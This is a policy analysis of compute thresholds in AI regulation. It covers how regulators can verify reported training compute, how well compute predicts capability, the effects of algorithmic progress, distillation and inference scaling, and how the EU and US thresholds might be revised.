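A regulator that knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can still catch a large lie. If the developer in the hardware example reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^25, that figure would imply that its chips ran at only 12 percent utilisation, well below the usual range. The regulator can also check electricity use, because providers have to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100 chips with a facility of about 10 megawatts, which would use 21,600 megawatt-hours in 90 days.

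Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. Software that analyses such data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. The records don't cover training in a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split a run between several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures that Erben and colleagues cite, so the EU would often need another government's help or the cloud company's consent.

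### Finding undeclared runs

A developer might also not report a training run at all. To find such runs, a regulator has to know who has enough chips for them. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This could expose false declarations as well as missing ones, but only to the extent that performance tracks compute.

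Public information is enough to locate only some of the clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with more resources could probably find many others. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used.

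Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The 10,000-chip cluster in the hardware example is right at this limit. But about 3,250 H100 chips at the same utilisation could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with only about a third of that power. Satellites are therefore better suited to finding runs far above the threshold than runs just over it.

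Inspectors could visit smaller sites once they had a reason to look. Ansari considers physical inspections feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Meters built into the chips could do that. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are not secure against an owner falsifying the count. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

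Whistleblowers can report a training run too small for satellites to detect, or a false compute figure for a publicly known run. EU law protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, as Mätzler reports. Whistleblowing works best for large projects, because small facilities employ fewer people who could come forward.

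## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

An accurate compute figure is useful to a regulator only if models with more training compute tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler break that assumption into steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, either through misuse or by failing when many people rely on it. These relationships are all imprecise, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still think it is the best tool regulators have for deciding which models to examine first.

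Their main evidence is scaling laws, which relate compute to loss. In data on 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs reached lower losses. The practical arguments are that developers know the compute figure before release and that it tracks their costs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Few university labs or small start-ups can spend that much, so a compute threshold spares them without a separate exemption.

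Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that completes a run above the threshold therefore probably has more money than the cost of the run suggests. But the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

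Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter that requires developers to notify the regulator and test their models. A developer might also have to protect a model's parameters from theft as soon as the model crosses the threshold, but should be able to drop precautions that the tests show are unnecessary. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, because small models can also infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

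Without a threshold to filter models, regulators would have to test all of them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no danger, which only the largest companies could afford.

### The case against compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much of the same argument for policymakers. Hooker ran the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how the law treats them.

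Cohere's first objection is that compute is only one source of capability. Developers can also clean their data, improve the model's architecture or fine-tune it better. Cohere cites Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B. However, this compares the models' sizes rather than their training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a better example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute as GPT-3, which is five years older, and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Heim and Koessler accept that this happens, but reply that methods improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

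Cohere also points to tasks on which models got worse as compute increased. Heim and Koessler answer that performance on some of these tasks recovered with further scaling. Such exceptions matter little when compute is used as a filter, unless they involve dangerous tasks.

A more serious worry is that developers will design models to stay under the compute threshold. Companies are deterred from training for less time because the model would be less capable, but they can still use methods that add capability without adding much to the measured compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. The EU's broad counting rules cover some of the first three but none of the fourth.

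Cohere complained in July 2024 that probably no existing model would reach the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present dangers. The claim about existing models was soon out of date. Llama 3.1 405B, released that same month, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and by 2025 Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because it covered too many models. The concern about present dangers is fair, since a compute threshold does nothing about fake sexual images or racial bias. Transformer agrees that these need other rules.

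### From compute to capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest direct test of how well training compute predicts capability. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It estimates how much of the difference in scores came from compute, from progress shared across the industry, from each developer's own methods, and from peculiarities of individual models.

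Compute explained 32 percent of the variation among all models and 45 percent among those from ten major developers. For frontier models, Mertens and colleagues give a figure of 80 to 90 percent, which they obtained by breaking down the score of the best model in each period, from Llama 2 70B at the start to GPT-4.5 at the end. This figure is the share of those models' performance that came from their size, not the share of the differences between leading models that compute explains.

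The effect of compute is large but gradual. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50 percent would be expected to score about 69 percent. Methods also mattered a lot. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th percentile. An efficient model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4.1 × 10^25, and the EU would presume systemic risk only for the second.

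A regulator may care more about the best model at a given level of compute than about the typical one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2 percent of fine-tuned models would beat at each amount of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

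Zhang and colleagues then checked whether score limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The limits held on four of six benchmarks, including one of difficult science questions, with an error of under 2 percentage points. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. The stable limits are more encouraging for thresholds than the wide spread of scores, because a filter needs to exclude only models that can't be dangerous. But the check covered models released up to March 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were only starting to spread. If skill at cyberattacks grows the way skill at mathematics does, the limit won't hold for it either.

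Erben and colleagues report that training compute predicts performance averaged over many tasks, though only weakly after fine-tuning, and that it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. Laws on frontier AI mostly concern a few specific abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, and average performance is a poor substitute for measuring those.

### How fast capability gets cheaper

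Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related the score to training compute with a simple equation:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of additional compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate could be anywhere from a factor of 1 to 50, depending on the Llama family used.

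Other estimates are just as uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the cheapest models to reach each capability level. Its estimate of 60 times a year comes from weighting the levels subjectively, while the median level gives 16 times. The table applies each rate for two years to a capability that initially required 10^25 FLOP.

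| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

Even at the lowest rate, within two years developers could train a model as capable as those the EU's threshold first covered with far less compute than the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

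The higher figures are open to doubt, partly because the data are thin. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that implies an absurd 244-million-fold improvement. Some of the gains may also be available only to large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as compute grows: the switch to transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. In the paper's experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a developer with little compute benefits much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. But the 88 percent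 depends on extrapolating from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

Distillation can weaken the link between training compute and capability much more abruptly. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. The official count leaves out the teacher's training, so a distilled model can have a low compute figure and still be nearly as capable as a model far above the threshold.

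Distillation trains one model, the student, mainly to copy what a stronger model, the teacher, can already do. The teacher is probably above the compute threshold, so its developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities, and it is likely to show them before the student does. The regulator would then have a warning but no control over the student, which may come from another company and may lack the teacher's safeguards.

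### Reinforcement learning and inference

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than 14 percent. That advice is out of date, since DeepSeek's R1 has exceeded 14 percent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

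The EU counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute but weights every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's progress came only from training after pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute their predecessors did to get the same results on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

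These gains may eventually require much more training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, though Epoch AI considers the supporting data thin. If Ord is even roughly right, developers will again need enormous training runs to keep improving their models, and training compute will recover some of its value as a proxy.

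Inference compute is harder to accommodate, because it can improve a model's answers with no further training. A model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures rather than experimental results, that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could break compute thresholds altogether, but adds that a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because the benefits level off until researchers find ways to extend them.

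One response is to include inference compute in the threshold, as Transformer suggests. But inference compute depends on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold when a student asks it for a summary and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem. The developer couldn't know the total before release, which would remove one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

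A regulator could instead supervise inference separately. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, classifies twenty ways of doing so:

- Six monitor use, for example by counting the tokens in each request or identifying the account holder.
- Seven verify what happened, for example through hardware that can prove which model produced an answer.
- Seven enforce limits, for example by capping a customer's requests or shutting down a deployment.

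Fifteen of the twenty need only technology that major providers already run commercially. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report how many tokens a model uses for reasoning, mostly because they bill for them. None of them offers per-request energy measurements, which Ansari rates as speculative.

Existing technology is still far from providing reliable supervision. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, and the ratings are based on commercial services, so they are weak evidence about open-weight models on private computers. A second rater agreed with Ansari on five of the seven mechanisms they both rated. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add supervision of inference.

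### Testing the proxy on recent models

The capability scores from Ho and colleagues allow a rough check on leading models from 2025. On their scale, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points, and a year of better methods adds about 0.3.

| Model | Capability score | Training compute | Compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.60 | Starting point | – |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.09 | About ten times GPT-4's pre-training | Weaker |
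| Grok 4 (2025) | 2.51 | About five times GPT-5's | Weaker than GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5's | Stronger |

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a model performing worse than its training compute would predict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that it had about ten times more pre-training than its predecessors and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. Ten times the compute and two years of better methods should have raised GPT-4's score from 1.60 to about 2.6, but GPT-4.5 scored only 2.09. Mertens and colleagues also found it inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

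GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher, and the title of an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* confirms that it used less compute. On Ho and colleagues' equation, an improvement of that size would otherwise have taken 28 times more compute. GPT-5 also outscored Grok 4, although its smaller training run should have left it 0.27 points behind. A regulator who ranked these three models by compute would have put GPT-5, the strongest, last.

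They were all frontier models, however. A filter only has to separate such models from the thousands of weaker ones, and compute is much better for that than for ranking frontier models.

Nobody outside the companies can properly run the same check on the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capability index in November, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that compute data are scarce for recent closed models. Denain (2025), *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, had to leave out many of the best earlier models, including o1, for the same reason. Public evidence for compute as a proxy is therefore weakest for the models that thresholds are mainly meant to catch. The EU's AI Office is in a better position because providers have to send it their compute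 estimates.

The apparent strength of the correlation also depends on the period studied. The top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the two and a half years that Mertens and colleagues studied. Even a 41-fold difference in efficiency is small compared with that growth, so the correlation between compute and capability looks very strong. But later models also had better methods, so part of the correlation reflects those methods rather than compute.

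Leading models released within a single year are much closer in capability. The ten best in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 points of each other, less than the gap that a fivefold difference in compute alone should produce. Differences in method can easily make a model trained with less compute outperform one trained with more. Compute is still informative when models released at the same time differ greatly in size. After accounting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

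A fixed compute threshold can pick out a group that contains most of the strongest models in any one year, but it can't mark the same level of capability from year to year because training methods improve. If methods become six times as compute-efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025.

### From capability to harm

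There is much less evidence linking capability to risk. The datasets behind the correlations above record benchmark scores but not harm. Erben and colleagues write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Cohere contrasts this with thresholds for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where researchers have established how the measurement relates to the danger.

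It isn't even clear whether the risk of accidents rises or falls as models become more capable. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick, but people also trust it with more important work. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

Greater capability more clearly raises the risk of misuse, since a model that can find software vulnerabilities is more useful to a criminal than one that can't. The amount of harm also depends on factors other than the model, and may fall as defenders start using AI too. Cohere points out that training data also matter. Leaving out virology papers barely changes training compute, but may make the model much less useful for building a biological weapon.

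Low capability is better evidence of safety than high capability is of danger. A model that can't write working attack code won't help anyone shut down a power grid, whatever the user intends, while a model that can write it may never cause any damage. This supports using compute to decide which models to leave alone, as long as models trained with little compute have little capability. Distillation and better methods make that less true each year for abilities that larger models already have. Transformer's argument is still reasonable for abilities that no model has yet shown: they will probably appear first in one of the largest training runs, where a compute threshold would require someone to look for them.

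## How can a compute threshold be kept up to date?

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, only a few models, including GPT-4, had used that much training compute. No model on the market had used 10^26 operations when President Biden's executive order adopted that figure the same year. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The figures remain unchanged in the laws that use them, while chips have improved and companies have spent far more on training.

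### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below it but that Epoch couldn't rule out. The count involves a lot of guesswork, and Epoch rated its estimate as precise for only nine of the 33. For several others it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, so they could be below the threshold if Epoch overestimated even slightly.

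In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. They used Epoch's records of notable models to project how future releases will be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focuses on 10^26 FLOP. Its median projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, that other models will trail the largest one in roughly the same pattern as from 2010 to 2024, and that the number of notable models will grow by 18 percent a year. In the low scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction. In the high scenario, companies build a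 trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

| Threshold | Forecast | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |
| 10^27 | Epoch AI | 2030 | Over 100 |

These forecasts are hard to check because Epoch's list ends in mid-2025 and there seems to be no equally thorough public count for 2026. The forecast for 10^25 looks plausible. Companies produced the 33 models in a little over two years, or about 14 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take 20 a year, and reaching 306 would take 78. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, which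 suggests a rate well above 20 a year.

The projection for 10^26 is more doubtful. Epoch's list has only two models with estimates that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and eight models with no numerical estimate, so it can't confirm even the ten models that Epoch expected by the start of 2026. The largest training runs may also have grown more slowly than Epoch assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 reinforced doubts about ever-larger pre-training runs, though it argues that the race to build them isn't over. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so growth of 4.6-fold a year would have brought the largest run to nearly 7 × 10^27 by November 2026, but EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at only about 10^27. Slower growth would only delay the crowding above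 10^26, since even Epoch's low scenario has 61 models there by 2030.

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning are right and the unit doesn't grow, each staff member would have three to nine models to supervise by the end of 2028, or fewer if companies have retired some.

### Raise it or lower it?

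The growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold. So is more efficient hardware, because cheaper computation brings more models above it. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

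Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve. In the table, both start at 10^25 FLOP. The first rises 4.6-fold a year, based on Epoch's growth rate. The second falls by a factor of six a year, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the decline in compute needed for a given capability.

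| Years later | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. But even if methods improved only twofold a year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 85 after two years.

Lowering the threshold to track a fixed capability soon becomes unworkable. Within three years it would be below 10^23 FLOP, a level that at least 324 models had probably passed by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of them would be harmless, since only the most efficient training methods can produce dangerous capabilities with so little compute. Regulators would have to test nearly every model despite the threshold.

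A threshold that follows the largest training runs stops covering models once others overtake them, even though they are as dangerous as before. How much this matters depends on whether an older level of capability can still do harm. Supervising another model of 2024 standard achieves little if software companies have already fixed the flaws such a model could find, or if criminals can download something better. But defences against biological weapons improve more slowly, and every additional developer with a capable model is another chance for safeguards to fail.

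Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A 2026 model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may well fall short of that standard, but the law still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider would have to contest the presumption. Raising the threshold would remove the presumption for many such models at once.

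Erben and colleagues also think the threshold should pick out the most advanced models. In their view, better algorithms make it increasingly difficult to use compute to track a specific level of capability.

### Ways of moving the threshold

Developers can plan most easily around a threshold fixed in a statute. New York and Illinois have followed California in using 10^26 operations, so a company can apply the same figure in all three states. But a legislature has to pass a new law every time the figure goes out of date.

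A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date rises automatically as that run gets larger. Kumar and Manning examined one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok 3 would have set this relative threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models with numerical compute estimates would have been above it, along with up to eight models without them. Epoch AI is less certain that the number would stay steady. For 2030, it projects 11 notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, but only 3 in its low scenario and 56 in its high scenario.

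Automatic adjustment makes a threshold less predictable. A developer that plans to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered while the largest run is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but exempt once a competitor completes a run of 10^27. The developer can't predict this, because companies rarely disclose their compute. One very large run would also exempt other companies' models from the law, even if the resulting model was disappointing, as GPT-4.5 was.

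Erben and colleagues start instead from the number of models a regulator should examine, and suggest the 10 to 20 most advanced. On Epoch's list, a threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered between 10 and 18 models, depending on how many of the eight models without compute estimates exceeded it. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered between 2 and 10, which leaves room for growth before the next revision. It makes more sense to use the ranking to choose a threshold and publish it in advance than to write the ranking into law, because developers could not know before training whether their models would make the top 20.

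This approach needs regular reviews, which Erben and colleagues also recommend, and monitoring by regulators and expert groups between reviews. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a threshold that was right at one annual review is too low by a factor of 4.6 at the next. After three years without a review, it is too low by a factor of almost 100.

Frequent changes are hard on developers, who may plan several years ahead. Erben and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model believing it is exempt, but the regulator changes how it counts compute before release. Lowering the threshold could have the same effect, though raising it would not. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by applying a lower threshold only to training runs that start after the change.

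California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes to the legislature. The department can't change the compute threshold itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report on carrying out the law, still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices facing the state.

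The EU has gone further by letting the Commission change the threshold itself, without a new law, under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes something similar for the United States in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). It argues that the current figures have no strong technical basis. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry.

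Letting an agency update the threshold is probably the best way to combine a predictable number with reasonably quick changes. But the agency may still decide not to act, and a definition based on capabilities would require tests that regulators trust enough to give them legal force.

### The European review

The Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least the summer of 2025, and planned to brief member states on it that September. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Epoch estimates that two models from the French developer Mistral used 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so both would be exempt if the threshold rose to 10^26, which may be why France cares. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has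 warned about AI's dangers, also supported a revision.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. It was still 10^25 FLOP in early December, four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

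The longer the Commission waits to raise the threshold, the more of its small staff's time goes to models that are no longer among the most advanced. Waiting did spare some providers, who had prepared for 10^25, from having to reassess their position just as enforcement began. But a higher threshold would mostly have released companies from duties, which is easier to adapt to than taking on new ones.

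### The American dispute over 10^25

In the United States, the debate has been about whether to adopt the European figure in the first place. In October 2026, a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which press reports attribute to Anthropic, was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked it in a post on X, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, as EconoTimes reported.

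Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and training runs of that size will get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for such a run in 2024 will fall to $3.5 million in 2026 and $1.75 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still probably an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models. The bill would cover large numbers of them only if it counted the original developer's compute as theirs.

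Supporters of the bill don't appear to have directly answered Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for federal legislation in general, which EconoTimes says he bases on dangers such as biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control. The best argument for 10^25 is that training methods have improved. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023, when the executive order set that threshold, would take about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later. A law meant to cover that level of capability would therefore need a threshold even lower than 10^25. Sacks's objection is convincing only if the law should cover just frontier models.

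The choice also depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Passing 10^25 FLOP would therefore not be enough to stop a release, and a small developer's main cost would be testing and reporting. A threshold of 10^25 is defensible as a first filter if those duties are light. If they are expensive, Congress could reserve them for models above a higher threshold, or add a revenue condition like California's to spare small companies.

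## Do parameter count and dataset size add anything?

Training compute is roughly the product of a model's parameter count and the number of tokens in its training data. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act also lists each separately, so the Commission has to consider them when it decides whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

Parameter count was a natural measure while developers improved language models mainly by making them larger. As long as models were trained on similar amounts of text, the largest also took the most compute to train. Some legal texts still use parameter count. Recital 98 of the AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, and President Biden's executive order set a minimum of tens of billions of parameters.

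When the European Commission turned that recital into a working threshold, it replaced the parameter count with training compute, which reflects the size of both the model and the dataset. It set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

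Size still matters when a developer's methods stay the same. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model scored higher in nearly every pair, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Size was a much worse guide to performance between developers. Two of the smaller models differed by 24.4 points, more than any developer's two models did. Similarly, the 0.6-billion-parameter model in *IronLLM* (2026) beat a model with 53 percent more parameters on 17 of 19 benchmarks.

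### Small models that beat large ones

Alibaba's Qwen team reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from March 2026, scores 79.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and 76.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. DeepSeek (2024) reported 75.9 and 59.1 percent on the same tests for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but miss Qwen3.5-4B, even though Qwen3.5-4B scores higher on both tests.

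The comparison makes the small model look somewhat better than it is, because it reasons at length before answering and DeepSeek-V3 generally doesn't. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Qwen3.5-4B produced about 240 million tokens on the firm's main set of tests, while Alibaba's flagship, with 397 billion parameters, produced 86 million. The small model also has much less factual knowledge. On a test of that knowledge, it answered 12.8 percent of the questions correctly, and on 80 percent of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

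*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures how quickly small models have improved. It defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, though the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. At that pace, a size threshold meant to track a fixed level of performance would have to fall from 100 billion parameters to 8 billion within a year. That twelvefold fall is steeper than the sixfold yearly fall in required training compute that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, probably in part because developers now train small models on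 far more data, which reduces the number of parameters needed but not the compute.

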